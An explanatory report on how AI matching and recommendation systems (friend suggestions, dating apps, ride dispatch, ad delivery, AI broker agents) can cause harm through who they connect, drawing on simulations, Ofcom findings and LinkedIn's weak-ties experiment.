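# Harms from AI systems that match and route people

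## How a matching system works and how a match can cause harm

A matching system is software that determines which people, audiences or resources come into contact with one another. Examples include friend suggestions on social networks, dating apps, job sites, ride-hailing dispatch, online advertising, and the AI agents that now look for a plumber or a job candidate on a user's behalf.

A harmful match is a connection that leads to harm even though the service might have shown or served each side separately without causing any. For example, a contact suggestion may show a child's account to an adult who is looking for children, and both accounts may look unremarkable to anyone who reads them. Discussion of harm from online services usually concerns content, such as a violent video or bad medical advice, rather than connections of this kind.

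The definition excludes harm that comes mainly from content, such as when a feed recommends a video about methods of self-harm. It also excludes telephone directories, which connect people only after the caller has chosen whom to ring. An advertisement is content, so advertising falls within the definition only to the extent that the harm depends on who receives it.

### From candidates to contact

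VK, a Russian social network, has about 194 million users in its friendship graph, which makes nearly 19 quadrillion possible pairs. No company can score that many, so large services work in stages. They first narrow the candidates with a broad pass that uses little computation, then score the remaining ones more carefully. *360Brew* (2025), a paper on LinkedIn's recommendation models, describes this process for posts, jobs and people.

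The broad pass collects candidates. On Facebook, these include friends of a user's friends and people in the same groups, according to Meta's public description of the feature, *Facebook People You May Know AI system*. Instagram adds popular accounts from the user's region and accounts related to topics the user has recently engaged with, according to Meta's *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system*. A common technique turns each user and each candidate into a list of numbers and keeps every candidate whose list is similar enough to the user's. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models to Overcome Recommender System Challenges* (2025) describes this stage as favouring recall over precision, meaning it should miss few relevant candidates even if it lets in many irrelevant ones.

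Next the system predicts how a user will respond to a possible match. In *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation*, Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov (2026) describe in unusual detail how VK does this. They trained a model on 1.4 billion past suggestions, counting a suggestion as a success if the user added the friend and as a failure if the user ignored or hid it. The model gives each person two lists of numbers, one for receiving suggestions and one for being suggested. To score a pair, it multiplies the first list of the person receiving the suggestion by the second list of the person being suggested.

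Most of the useful information came from the network and little from the profile. The team measured quality as the chance that the model ranks an accepted suggestion above a rejected one for the same user, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Age, gender and number of friends alone scored 0.524. Learned representations of individual accounts, without those traits, scored 0.600, and the combination scored 0.628. A moderator who reads profiles one at a time therefore sees the data that has least to do with who meets whom.

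Facebook's system predicts whether the viewer will send a friend request and whether the other person will accept it. For users in the United States, one signal it uses to predict acceptance is the percentage of past requests the suggested person has accepted. Other things being equal, the system therefore seems likely to favor suggesting accounts that accept nearly everyone. This is harmless for a sociable adult, but it could expose a lonely thirteen-year-old with the same record to people who would harm them.

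The system then ranks the candidates by score, filters them and shows the top of the list. Facebook's filter removes profiles that may break the company's rules, and Instagram's also removes blocked and deactivated accounts. A block applies to a pair of people, but only after one of them has had reason to block the other. Neither description mentions checking whether two accounts that are each acceptable should be matched with each other, though such short public summaries may not list every safeguard.

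After a system shows people a match, they may make contact, and the system learns from the result. Instagram uses dismissed suggestions to adjust later ones, and VK periodically retrains its model on a fresh copy of the graph. In a two-week live test, VK's new ranker raised friend additions from recommendations by 16% over the previous one, so changing the software alone changed who became friends with whom. Utushkin and colleagues also reported the number of people adding friends, time spent in the feed and the speed of the system. None of these measures could detect a harmful match, and the training rule counts an accepted request as a success whatever happens afterwards.

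*Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, warns that if an adult has a pattern of adding many children, a system that recommends connections could suggest that adult to other children. Each new contact also gives the adult mutual friends with other children, and young people tend to take mutual friends as a sign that a stranger is safe. Ofcom presents this loop as a possibility and does not estimate how often it occurs. In its survey, 30% of people aged 11 to 18 had added contacts through routes such as friend suggestions, quick adds and connection requests. That figure includes both the platform's suggestions and approaches that other users made on their own.

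### Who chooses, and who can refuse

The stages above describe a system that offers a list and leaves the choice to a person. Other designs divide the choice differently.

Palomares, Porcel and colleagues (2020), in *Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, distinguish one-sided from reciprocal recommendation of people. One-sided recommendation predicts how much user x will like user y, and succeeds if x is satisfied. Their example is suggesting whom to follow on Twitter. Reciprocal recommendation, common in dating and hiring, succeeds only if both sides agree. It needs a prediction in each direction and a rule for combining the two. Many systems use the harmonic mean, which gives lopsided interest a lower score than the ordinary average does. If x's predicted interest in y is 0.9 and y's in x is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18.

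Requiring mutual interest does not reliably prevent harmful matches. An adult who wants to reach lonely teenagers and a teenager who wants attention from someone older can each score 0.9 for interest in the other, so the harmonic mean of their scores is also 0.9.

The two people in the pair are rarely the only ones whose interests count. Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Personalization*, analyse recommenders as scoring functions that may combine the interests of the consumer who receives a recommendation, the provider of the recommended item and the platform. A high score may therefore reflect the provider's or platform's interests as well as how much the user will like the result. In advertising, for example, the advertiser sets a permitted audience and bids to reach it, while the platform estimates who will click and chooses who within that audience sees the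 advertisement. This last choice is called ad delivery, and the advertiser may know little about it.

Central assignment, or dispatch, goes further by removing the list. A ride-hailing passenger normally gets one driver. The software may also consider many riders at once, so a pairing depends on people outside it. Suppose Ana is two minutes from driver 1 and three from driver 2, while Ben is four minutes from driver 1 and nine from driver 2. Their combined wait is eleven minutes if Ana gets her nearest driver, but seven if she gets driver 2. If a safety rule forbids pairing Ana with driver 2, Ben waits five minutes longer, though nothing about him or his trip has changed.

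A broker agent is an AI agent that searches for, selects, contacts or hires people or businesses on a user's behalf. It can find candidates across the open web, not just among one platform's members, and it can write the first message. Depending on how much freedom it has, it may show the user only the candidate it picked. That candidate may not know that software made the choice.

### A harm that belongs to the pair

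Matching can raise risk even when the people being matched stay the same. Suppose a service pairs 100,000 adults with 100,000 teenagers, one to one, for conversation practice. Suppose also that 2% of the adults are dangerous and 10% of the teenagers are especially vulnerable. If the service pairs people at random, it will match a dangerous adult with an especially vulnerable teenager in about 200 pairs, or 0.2% of the total (2% × 10%).

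Now suppose the service matches on shared activity. A tenth of the adults and a tenth of the teenagers use late-night chat groups, and the service pairs these adults with these teenagers. The groups attract 70% of the dangerous adults and 70% of the vulnerable teenagers. Among the 10,000 late-night pairs, 14% of the adults are dangerous and 70% of the teenagers are vulnerable, so 980 of the pairs are risky. The other 90,000 pairs add about 20. The total is about 1,000, or 1% of all pairs, which is five times the rate under random matching.

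Under both schemes, the service has the same 2,000 dangerous adults and 10,000 vulnerable teenagers, with the same profiles, so a reviewer who judged each account separately would reach the same verdicts. Nobody designed the service to bring these people together. Shared activity is a sensible criterion for matching, but here it happens to correlate with danger among the adults and vulnerability among the teenagers. Criminologists make the related point that crime rates can rise because offenders and suitable targets meet more often with nobody there to intervene, even if no more people are inclined to offend.

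Some of the risk may come from the circumstances of the meeting rather than from either person's profile. In *Designing AI for Online-to-Offline Safety Risks with Young Women*, Zytko and Aljasim (2022) asked young women to build models for judging the risk of meeting people through matching apps. The women considered factors such as the crime rate at the meeting place, the number of people attending and reviews from other women. Their models differed so much that the researchers suggest a separate risk model for each user. These early results from a design study show what the participants regard as risky, but they don't establish whether those factors predict assault.

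### What to count

The factor of five in the example is an over-representation ratio, which is how often a kind of match occurs in one group divided by how often it occurs in a comparison group. Meta's internal figures on suggestions of minors to suspicious adults can also be used to calculate such a ratio. The ratio is easy to misread. Its meaning depends on the comparison group, so a ratio against random pairing measures something different from a ratio against last year's ranking. It also doesn't show how common the matches are, since a rise from one pair in a million to five in a million still gives a ratio of five. Finally, the ratio can have an upper limit. In the example, 2% of adults are dangerous and each has one partner, so risky pairings cannot exceed 2% and the ratio cannot exceed ten, however badly the service matches people.

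Most risky pairings do not end in injury. Several steps separate a pairing from an injury, and the ratio can change at each step. The table continues the example with invented rates for what happens after the service shows the two people to each other.

| Per 100,000 pairs | Random pairing | Matching on shared activity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous adult shown to vulnerable teenager | 200 | 1,000 | 5 |
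| The two make contact | 40 | 400 | 10 |
| The teenager comes to serious harm | 2 | 20 | 10 |

Contact follows 20% of risky pairings under random matching and 40% under activity matching, because people with something in common are more likely to reply. A ranker that selects for predicted acceptance also tends to raise the rate of contact. A study that counted only the pairings the service displayed would therefore understate the difference between the two methods, and a study that counted only injuries would have two cases in the random group, too few to support a firm conclusion. Under activity matching, 1% of matches are risky, but 0.02% (20 in 100,000) are harmful, meaning that they lead to harm.

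These numbers do not yet measure how much harm the system caused, because that depends on what would have happened without the match. Random pairing is a convenient baseline, but a service that stopped matching people by activity would probably not pair them at random. It might leave them to search for themselves. Suppose that eight of the 20 teenagers would then have met a dangerous adult anyway, through the chat groups. The matching accounts for the other 12 injuries, provided that without it the adults who harmed those 12 would not have found other teenagers to harm. Nobody can observe both outcomes for a single pair, because the two people either were matched or were not.

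### Five kinds of harm

In a dangerous pairing, as in the example, the system brings two parties together and one harms the other. Such pairings don't always involve children. A dispatch system might send a driver with two unproven complaints about his conduct to pick up a woman travelling alone from a bar at two in the morning, but the same driver might take a family to the airport at noon without incident.

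A matching system can deliver harmful material to susceptible people without anyone intending harm. Most people can ignore an advertisement for a fasting app, but a system that learns from clicks shows it more and more to those who respond, such as a woman recovering from anorexia. *The Users Aren't Alright* (2022), a paper on recommendations and mental illness, points out that recommenders rely heavily on the past behaviour of a user and of similar users, which may be the wrong guide for someone who is ill. The paper also argues that recommended items can be unsafe in combination even when each one alone would raise little concern. Fraudsters benefit from the same mechanism, because a system designed to get clicks will find the people most likely to answer a scam.

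When a system excludes someone from an opportunity, there is no harmful contact to count. Suppose a warehouse company asks a system to advertise a supervisor's job to every adult in a city. Men click slightly more often in the first hour, so the system shows the advertisement mostly to men from then on, and a well-qualified woman never learns of the vacancy. The harm comes from a match that did not happen, so it strictly falls outside the definition of a harmful match. But it still results from the system's choice of who meets whom, and one can still compare how often the system showed the advertisement to men and to women.

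Crowding, or congestion, arises because people have limited time. Abdollahpouri and colleagues note that recommending an attractive job to one applicant adds a competitor for everyone else who wants it, whereas recommending a hit song to one listener takes nothing from other listeners. If an app suggests the same highly rated therapist to 400 people, each suggestion is reasonable on its own. But if she can take only 20 people, the other 380 wait for a reply while her colleagues have free hours.

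The last kind of harm is a slow change in the shape of a network. Suppose school-leavers in a divided town join a service that suggests friends of friends, and every suggestion is sensible. Ten years later, the two halves of the town have very few friends in common, and news of jobs in one half no longer reaches the other. Some of this would have happened anyway through homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect. Because no single match caused the harm, checking matches one by one will not reveal it. Finding it requires comparing the whole network over time with one that grew under different suggestions.

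### Is the category needed?

One objection is that harm from a match seems to be content harm under a new name, since a profile is itself content, made of words and pictures that the platform displays. American platforms can make a legal version of this argument under Section 230, the US law that bars courts from treating online services as the publishers of what others post. The objection is right in some cases. If an account openly solicits children, removing it is ordinary moderation, and considering whom it was matched with adds nothing.

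It does not cover the example of the 100,000 pairs, where the number of risky pairings rose fivefold while the content stayed the same. A remedy that works only on profiles would have to remove dangerous adults whom nobody has yet identified or shut out vulnerable teenagers who have done nothing wrong, while changing the matching rule requires neither. Ofcom makes a similar distinction in practice between content recommender systems, which fill a user's feed, and network recommender systems, which suggest people and groups to connect with. It assesses network recommender systems as a separate risk factor for grooming.

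Software can contribute to a harm without excusing the groomer, the fraudster or the violent driver who commits it. The other objection, a moral one, is that blaming the software seems to let the wrongdoer off. Ofcom attributes most illegal harm online to intentional misuse, but the matching rule can still affect how many children a groomer reaches, even when it doesn't affect his intentions. The objection also hardly applies to the crowded therapist or the divided town, where there is no wrongdoer.

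When an offender finds victims through a matching system, the system's contribution to the harm depends largely on how many he would have found without it. If an ordinary search would have led him to the same victims, the system added little, and the objection to examining its part is close to correct. If he would have found only a fifth as many, there seems to be little reason to leave its part unexamined.

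## What theory and simulation predict

In a simulation, a researcher can run the same population under two matching rules, or with no suggestions at all, and compare the results, which is impossible with real people. But the researcher has to decide whom the simulated people accept, whom they drop and what changes their minds. Changing these assumptions reverses some predictions but not others.

### A feedback loop in three rounds

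A feedback loop arises when a system's suggestions change the data behind its next suggestions. Suppose an online forum has 100 members, 70 from a town and 30 from nearby villages. Each starts with ten followers and receives ten suggestions per round. The software has no data on where members live. It suggests accounts in proportion to their followers, so the villagers' share of all followers is also their share of the next round's suggestions. Members accept 60% of suggested accounts from their own group and 30% from the other.

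In the first round, 700 suggestions point to townspeople, who gain 357 followers, and 300 point to villagers, who gain 117. The last column of the table changes one assumption, so that only villagers prefer their own group and townspeople accept 45% of all suggestions.

| After round | Townspeople's followers | Villagers' followers | Villagers' share | Villagers' share if only they prefer their own |
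|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 700 | 300 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 1,057 | 417 | 28.3% | 31.3% |
| 2 | 1,423 | 527 | 27.0% | 32.4% |
| 3 | 1,795 | 633 | 26.1% | 33.2% |

When both groups prefer their own equally, the average villager ends with 21 followers and the average townsperson with nearly 26. Homophily causes most of this gap. If the software had ignored popularity and always sent 30% of suggestions to villagers, their share after three rounds would be not much higher, at 26.9%. The loop matters more in later rounds, when it keeps lowering the villagers' share, which would otherwise level off just below 25%. If only the villagers prefer their own, the same software raises their share.

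Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau (2018), in *Algorithmic Glass Ceiling in Social Networks*, studied how account suggestions affect a disadvantaged group's presence among a network's most popular accounts. In their model, newcomers tend to link to popular accounts and to their own group, and the proportion of accounts with k followers falls roughly as k to the power −β. In slides on this line of work, Stoica (2020) gives a β above 3 for the minority and below 3 for the majority, so the minority has fewer very popular accounts than expected for its size. If the exponents are 3.2 and 2.8, the ratio of minority to majority accounts falls by 60% with every tenfold rise in followers. One of the recommenders they analysed takes two random steps, from a user to a contact and then to one of that contact's contacts. Such walks reach well-connected accounts more often, which widens the gap.

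The researchers also ran standard recommendation methods on Instagram data. Among the most influential 0.1% of users, men made up 48% but received 74% of the recommendations, according to NYU Journalism's *How algorithms pick winners and losers*. An influential man was therefore about three times as likely to be recommended as an influential woman. Stoica told the magazine that the algorithms had amplified this glass ceiling, not created it.

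Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, point out that the theoretical part of that work needs strong assumptions, including an existing inequality between the groups and one particular recommender. They followed the loop for 20 rounds on a sample of 500,000 users and 2.8 million links from Tuenti, a Spanish social network. They split the users by age, then changed some labels and links to create minorities of different sizes and degrees of homophily. They defined homophily as the share of a group's links that stay inside the group, minus the group's share of the population. If a minority makes up 30% of users and sends 72% of its links to its own members, its homophily is 0.42. A negative value means members link outside their group more than chance would predict.

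In each round, a fifth of the users received three suggestions and accepted one on average. Minorities whose members tended to link to each other received more than their share of suggestions, while the minority whose members tended to link outside the group received slightly less. The effect was strong for a method that learns from patterns of links across the whole network and for one based on random walks. It was weak for a method that counts mutual friends and for one that picks friends of friends at random.

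The effect on individuals was more consistent than the effect on groups. Accounts that were already popular became more so in every network, in both the minority and the majority. In one minority whose members tended to connect with each other, the most popular 1% received over 75% of the group's suggestions after five rounds. Ofcom's warning about adults who add many children describes this kind of loop.

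Fabbri and colleagues found that how users chose from the list made little difference. However, their simulated users chose by position or at random, never by group, so the finding does not cover the kind of preference in the forum example. Their network also gained links only through suggestions and never lost any. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that a minority's change in visibility depends on the algorithm, the initial homophily and the minority's size. It is therefore unsafe to predict which group a recommender will favour without measuring the network it works on.

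### Effects that arrive late

Real networks also grow without suggestions, as new members join and meet people through friends. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, added this growth. Their simulation starts with 100 people in two equal groups, and five more join at each step. Newcomers link to some strangers, then to friends of those new contacts. For part of the run, the software also suggests links to everyone. The researchers define the effect of suggestions at time T as the difference between two versions of the network at that time:

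Effect at T = (measure with suggestions) − (the same measure without them)

One of the study's measures is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same number of links and approaches 1 when one person has them all. Suggesting random friends of friends lowered the coefficient at first, because these suggestions are less biased towards popular people than the network's own growth. After the suggestions stopped, the coefficient rose well above its level in a network that never had suggestions. Existing members had gained extra links through the suggestions, while people who joined later received no suggestions. As more newcomers arrived, the older members became a small, well-connected minority.

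A company that measured inequality only while the feature was running would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that measured it afterwards. The later rise in inequality depends on people being able to add links without losing any. When Zhang and colleagues made users drop an old link for each new one, the delayed effect shrank.

The software's suggestions also affect links it never suggested. Suppose it introduces Bruno to Alice, and Farah later joins, befriends Bruno and meets Alice through him. Farah's link to Alice appears natural, but it would not have formed that way without the earlier suggestion. In the simulation, such indirect links remained common after suggestions stopped, and they slowed the network's return to its natural course. If a service introduced a dangerous adult to one child, the same process could lead him to that child's friends, even after the service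 stopped suggesting him.

Zhang and colleagues used the simulation to check two common ways of measuring a recommender's effect. The first was to compare the network before and after suggestions began. This gave about double the true effect of friend-of-friend suggestions on clustering, the tendency of a person's contacts to know one another. For a recommender that paired people with similar traits, the estimated effect was in the wrong direction. The second was to give suggestions to a random half of users. This also produced errors, because treated users' new links changed the network around untreated users, a problem called interference. The errors remained after the researchers adjusted for it. Live tests of contact suggestions, such as LinkedIn's, have the same problem.

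Some studies may appear to contradict each other because they use different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues note that linking friends of friends can reduce segregation compared with the starting network, yet increase it compared with a network that gained random links instead. The effect also depends on whether people prefer suggestions from their own group. In models where they do, friend-of-friend links increase separation, but when people accept both groups equally, the links can bring the groups together.

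### When opinions change with the links

In the models above, people's contacts change while their opinions stay fixed. *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (Santos, Lelkes and Levin, 2021) describes a model in which both change. The simulated software favours links between people who already share many contacts. This creates close groups whose members take their opinions from one another, so opinions divide even though nobody is trying to avoid disagreement. The researchers also simulated populations in which some people soften their views after meeting opponents and others harden theirs. In those populations, connecting people with few shared contacts moderated opinions.

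Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, built a broader model that contains the 2021 link rule as a special case. The probability that the software gives a person a particular new contact is:

P = ρH + (1 − ρ)S

Here H measures similarity of opinion, S measures shared contacts, and ρ sets the weight of each. When ρ is 0, only shared contacts count, as in the 2021 model. S is proportional to the number of shared contacts raised to the power η, apart from a little noise that gives people with no shared contacts a chance of being chosen. Suppose a user shares four contacts with Carla and one with David. The software is about four times as likely to choose Carla as David if η is 1, and about 64 times as likely if η is 3. A similar exponent, β, controls how strongly H favours people with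 close opinions.

Each person accepts one suggestion and drops an existing contact at random. Everyone then keeps 99% of their previous opinion and adds a pull from their contacts' average influence, which levels off for contacts with extreme views. With the settings used, a connected network whose links stay fixed or change at random always reaches agreement. Any division in the simulation must therefore come from the recommendations, but the simulation doesn't estimate how much recommendations add to divisions that have other causes.

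Both kinds of similarity divided people when the software relied on them strongly enough. Opinion-based suggestions divided people at a lower strength and tended to produce two separate camps of about equal size. Suggestions based on shared contacts produced one large group and many small ones. But when the software already sorted people strongly by opinion, a weak preference for shared contacts kept the network connected and made opinions less extreme. This happened only when the weight on opinion was between about 0.5 and 0.75. The result changes the conclusion one might draw from the 2021 model, because it shows that shared contacts can help hold a network together even though they can divide it when they are the only criterion.

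*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026), another simulation study, also found that friend-of-a-friend links split a network into many pieces. However, it found that these links increased polarisation compared with letting people connect to anyone who shared their opinion, whereas Dantas Franco and colleagues found the highest polarisation with opinion-based suggestions. A literature review in *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* describes earlier work by Mäs and Bischofberger, who found that whether personalisation polarises people depends largely on how the model assumes opinions change. The prediction that recommendations can reshape a network is fairly secure, but predictions about their effect on opinions are much less so.

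### Harm the recommender never shows

A recommender can also change what people look for elsewhere. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, modelled a service that filters out every harmful item perfectly. The team included three researchers at Meta. Their simulated user either clicks on a recommendation or looks for something independently, and only the independent search can lead to harm:

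Probability of harm = (1 − probability of a click) × (probability that an independent choice is harmful)

If the user's tastes never change, the recommendations most likely to get clicks are also the safest, because every click replaces an independent search. Chee and colleagues proved that in that case, adding a harm penalty to the software's objective would not change the best policy.

The result changes if people come to like more of what they consume. Suppose a service can recommend gentle exercise videos, which a user clicks 60% of the time, or strict dieting videos, which she clicks 70% of the time. Otherwise she searches for herself, and 5% of the choices she makes that way are harmful, such as forums that encourage anorexia. If her tastes stay fixed, the risk is 1.5% with the dieting videos (30% × 5%) and 2% with the exercise videos (40% × 5%). But if months of dieting videos raise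 the harmful share of her own choices to 20%, the risk with those videos becomes 6% (30% × 20%), compared with 2% with exercise videos and 5% with no recommendations.

Chee and colleagues tested several recommendation policies on simulated users whose initial tastes came from real film ratings. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb rated it "severe" for violence, drug use or another parental concern. For science fiction, a policy that assumed fixed tastes led to harmful choices 5.4% of the time. A policy that allowed for changing tastes reduced this to 3.7%, and users clicked its recommendations more often (81% against 75%). For fantasy, the improvement was smaller, from 4.0% to 3.4%. Random recommendations did worst in every genre because users often ignored them and searched for themselves.

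These tests compare policies with one another, not with having no recommender, so they don't show that recommendations increased harm overall. Recommendations do that only if, as in the dieting example, the change in taste outweighs the searches they replace. The model also assumes that consuming something makes people want more of it. If users grew tired of a subject, the effect could reverse.

The same process could occur when a service suggests people. The service might remove every recruiter for a violent group from its suggestions but keep suggesting the group's admirers, and some users might then seek out the recruiters on their own. This is an inference, because Chee and colleagues modelled items and not people.

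### Crowded markets

In a simple model of congestion, 100 clients seek help from 100 providers, such as therapists, who each have room for one client. If every client contacts one provider at random, the chance that a given provider hears from nobody is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. About 37 providers therefore have a free place, and the same number of clients go without help. If every client instead contacts the same top-rated provider because software recommends it, 99 go without. Letting clients try again would fill more of the free places, but some clients would wait longer for help.

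Easier search can make this worse. Suppose there are as many clients as providers, and each provider has time to read ten requests a week. When requests take effort to write, each client sends five, and providers read them all. Then AI agents reduce the work to almost no effort, and each client sends 50. Each provider now receives 50 requests and reads ten, so on average ten of each client's requests are read. The same number would be read if every client sent only ten. But no client can safely cut back alone, because one who sends ten while the others send 50 can expect only two to be read.

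In this example, crowding limits the gain from easier search but doesn't remove it, because ten readings are still better than five. The gain could disappear if writing the original five requests had forced clients to choose suitable providers. Providers might then spend twice as long reading and find fewer good matches.

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask whether AI agents that search on people's behalf could create enough congestion to cancel out the gains from easier search. They do not answer the question, but they distinguish search within a platform, where software can compare all candidates with almost no effort, from search in the wider world, where no one organises the candidates. Congestion seems easier to control within a platform, because the operator can limit requests or spread them among providers.

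Hadfield and Koh argue that when many AI buyers make small, independent mistakes, the effects on prices tend to cancel out, but not when the buyers share a bias, such as a preference for certain marketplaces. Shared biases should also cause congestion, because agents built on the same model may all favour the same few providers.

### Platforms that earn from continued searching

Some matching services lose customers when they succeed. Suppose a dating app charges $20 a month and a subscriber has a 10% chance each month of finding a partner and leaving. The average subscription lasts ten months and brings in $200. If the app halves the monthly chance to 5%, the average subscription lasts twenty months and brings in $400. Making worse matches is then profitable unless the damage to the app's reputation drives away at least half its new subscribers.

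Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, simulated a similar conflict of interest, though without subscriptions or prices. Users repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with their contacts or cheat them. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Users try to replace contacts who cheat, and the recommender chooses the replacements. Users may also copy the behaviour of contacts who are doing better than them.

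Users asked for new contacts most often when the recommender suggested cheats and least often when it suggested cooperators, because satisfied users stopped asking. Carvalho then trained recommenders to maximise the number of requests. These recommenders generally left few cooperators, although about half the population still cooperated in the 30-person version. Matching cooperators with cooperators and cheats with cheats also led to less cooperation than random matching. Carvalho suggests this happened because separated cheats had fewer cooperators to imitate, but did not test that explanation.

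Competition between recommenders increased cooperation in the simulation. Carvalho gave 10% of 1,000 users a recommender that suggested cooperators. The rest got one that suggested people at random, as a stand-in for a service that maximises requests. By the end, about 56% of users had the better recommender and 47% of the population cooperated, compared with 6% when everyone used random suggestions. This result depends on users being able to see that another recommender works better and switch to it freely. On a real dating app, a user may not know whether poor matches are due to the software, bad luck or a shortage of suitable people nearby. The conflict of interest arises wherever a successful match ends the payments. Theory cannot show whether a company acts on it, which would take evidence from company records.

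### A few meetings or many AI clones

AI agents might make it easier to search for a match by standing in for both people. In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Liang (2025) compares meeting a few people in person with searching through AI clones, which are models trained to imitate particular individuals. Some dating platforms had begun to simulate conversations between users' clones by 2024.

Liang represents a personality as k numbers, one for each trait. The person searching is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, and everyone else is at a random point inside it. The closer two people are, the more compatible they are. A meeting reveals the true distance. A person's clone is their true position plus random error in every trait, and the platform picks the candidate whose clone is closest to the searcher's clone.

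With one trait, the best match among m people met in person is on average 1/(m + 1) away from the searcher, so meeting more people can bring the distance arbitrarily close to zero. The platform cannot do this, because errors in two clones may hide a real difference between the people even when the clones match exactly. If each clone's error has a standard deviation of 0.05, a person whose clone matches perfectly is still about 0.056 away on average, so meeting 17 people in person gives a better expected result than searching any number of clones.

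Liang proves that some finite number of meetings always beats an unlimited search through clones, and that two meetings are enough when there are enough traits. In a simulation with 10,000 clones and an error variance of 0.05, two meetings began to beat searching the clones at about 150 traits.

The theorem implies that with many independent traits, neither method does much better than picking a stranger, though two meetings do slightly better than the other method. This is because almost everyone is far from the centre when there are many traits. The average distance to one random person is k/(k + 1) for k traits, which is 0.9934 for 150 traits. Choosing the better of two people reduces it to 0.9901.

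How much the result matters in practice depends on whether compatibility involves that many traits. If a few traits matter most, or if a few can predict the rest, clones could still be useful. Liang cites studies suggesting that compatibility cannot easily be reduced to a few traits. More accurate clones would also help, because the distance to the best match shrinks to zero as the errors do. Liang conjectures that using clones to draw up a shortlist of people to meet would add little when there are many traits, because the shortlist would resemble a random sample.

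The model also treats a clone's errors as random and independent from person to person. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on how well AI systems imitate individuals, describes a different failure, in which the AI reproduces the patterns of a population but misses the particular person. If clones err towards the average in this way, two people's clones may be similar even though the people are not, and adding more candidates would not solve that problem.

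Unequal data can also exclude people. Liang considers two groups with identical personalities, but one has given the platform more data, so its clones are more accurate. For a searcher from this data-rich group, the best match is equally likely to be in either group, yet as the number of candidates grows, the platform picks someone from the data-rich group more than half the time. With error variances of 0.05 for the data-rich group and 0.15 for the other, Liang's formula gives 51% for one trait and 84% for ten. A job applicant with little online history could therefore lose interviews without being any less suitable.

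Liang's result is about compatibility, not safety. In the model, a meeting reveals everything that matters about the other person, but a real fraudster can lie at a first meeting just as he can in the data that trains his clone. The advantage of meeting in person may therefore not extend to detecting danger.

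## Randomised experiments on live platforms

In a randomised experiment, a platform randomly assigns real users to groups that see different suggestions. If the groups are large, they start out alike on average, so a later difference too big to be luck must come from the suggestions. This holds only if the suggestions shown to one group don't affect the other, but they often do when a platform matches people. Zhang and colleagues note that few public studies have evaluated contact suggestions on real networks.

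### LinkedIn and weak ties

Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn tested different versions of "People You May Know", its feature for suggesting contacts, on more than 20 million members. Karthik Rajkumar, Guillaume Saint-Jacques and colleagues later used these tests to study how contacts lead to jobs, and published the results in *Science* in 2022.

The experiments tested the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1973 theory that weak ties are especially useful for finding work because acquaintances know things that close friends don't. But recent studies of large networks had found that close contacts were more likely than distant ones to lead to a job.

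LinkedIn's feature combines three predictions: whether the member will send an invitation, whether the other person will accept, and how much the two will interact afterwards. LinkedIn adjusted these so that some versions suggested more people who shared many contacts with the member, while others suggested more people who shared few. The 2015 tests covered over 4 million members, who made 19 million new connections, and the 2019 tests covered more than 16 million, who made about 2 billion.

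The researchers counted a job as coming through a connection if, when the member joined the company, the connection had worked there for at least a year and the two had been connected for at least a year. They used only the differences in connections caused by random assignment, because ambitious people may both collect acquaintances and change jobs often, which could bias a simple comparison of members with many and few weak ties. Suppose 10,000 members who see one version make 1,000 more weak ties than 10,000 who see another, and later have three more job moves through connections. That is 0.003 job moves per extra weak tie, provided the versions affected jobs only by changing connections.

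The experiment found that weaker ties were more useful for getting a job, although simple correlations in LinkedIn's data had again favoured close contacts. The chance that a new connection led to a job rose with the number of shared contacts up to about ten, and then fell. When the researchers measured closeness by how often two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties helped most. Weak ties also led to more job applications than strong ties in industries that rely heavily on software, but to fewer in less digital industries.

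The measure of success is indirect. A member who joined a connection's company counts as a success even if the connection did not help. Such coincidences should be more common between people who share many contacts, since those people tend to work in the same field, so they are unlikely to explain why weaker ties did better.

### Testing on people who had not been told

LinkedIn did not tell members about the tests, UPI (2022) reported. The company said its user agreement covered everything it did, according to Infopackets' *LinkedIn Defends Testing On Users*.

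The bioethicist Craig Klugman rejected that defence in the Hastings Center's *Clicking 'Accept' Is Not Informed Consent*. He counted 46 pages of terms and policies that members would have to read to learn that LinkedIn could experiment on them. Members who objected could only close their accounts. American rules on research with human subjects do not bind a private company like LinkedIn. An ethics board at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology approved the study, but Klugman questioned what the board had considered. He pointed out that when advance knowledge would spoil an experiment, researchers can still describe it in general terms, ask people to take part, and explain the details afterwards.

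LinkedIn had to show members some version of the feature, and nobody knew beforehand which version was best for finding work. The earlier correlations would have pointed to the wrong one. This is a good reason to run the experiment, but it doesn't explain why LinkedIn could not have told members about it.

Asking for consent shrinks an experiment's sample and can bias it. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes two experiments in which French job seekers received recommendations from different algorithms after agreeing to take part. About one in five of those invited agreed each time (18,947 of 102,314 in 2022 and 30,973 of 150,000 in 2023). People who agree may be keener to find work than those who ignore the email, so the results may not apply to everyone.

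### How "Who to Follow" changed Twitter

Twitter introduced its "Who to Follow" suggestions to all users over about a week in the summer of 2010. There was no control group, so this was not a randomised experiment. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after. New follows rose by 22%, to 9.5 million a day. Twitter released no other major product at the time, so the suggestions probably caused most of the sudden rise, though some of these follows might have happened later anyway.

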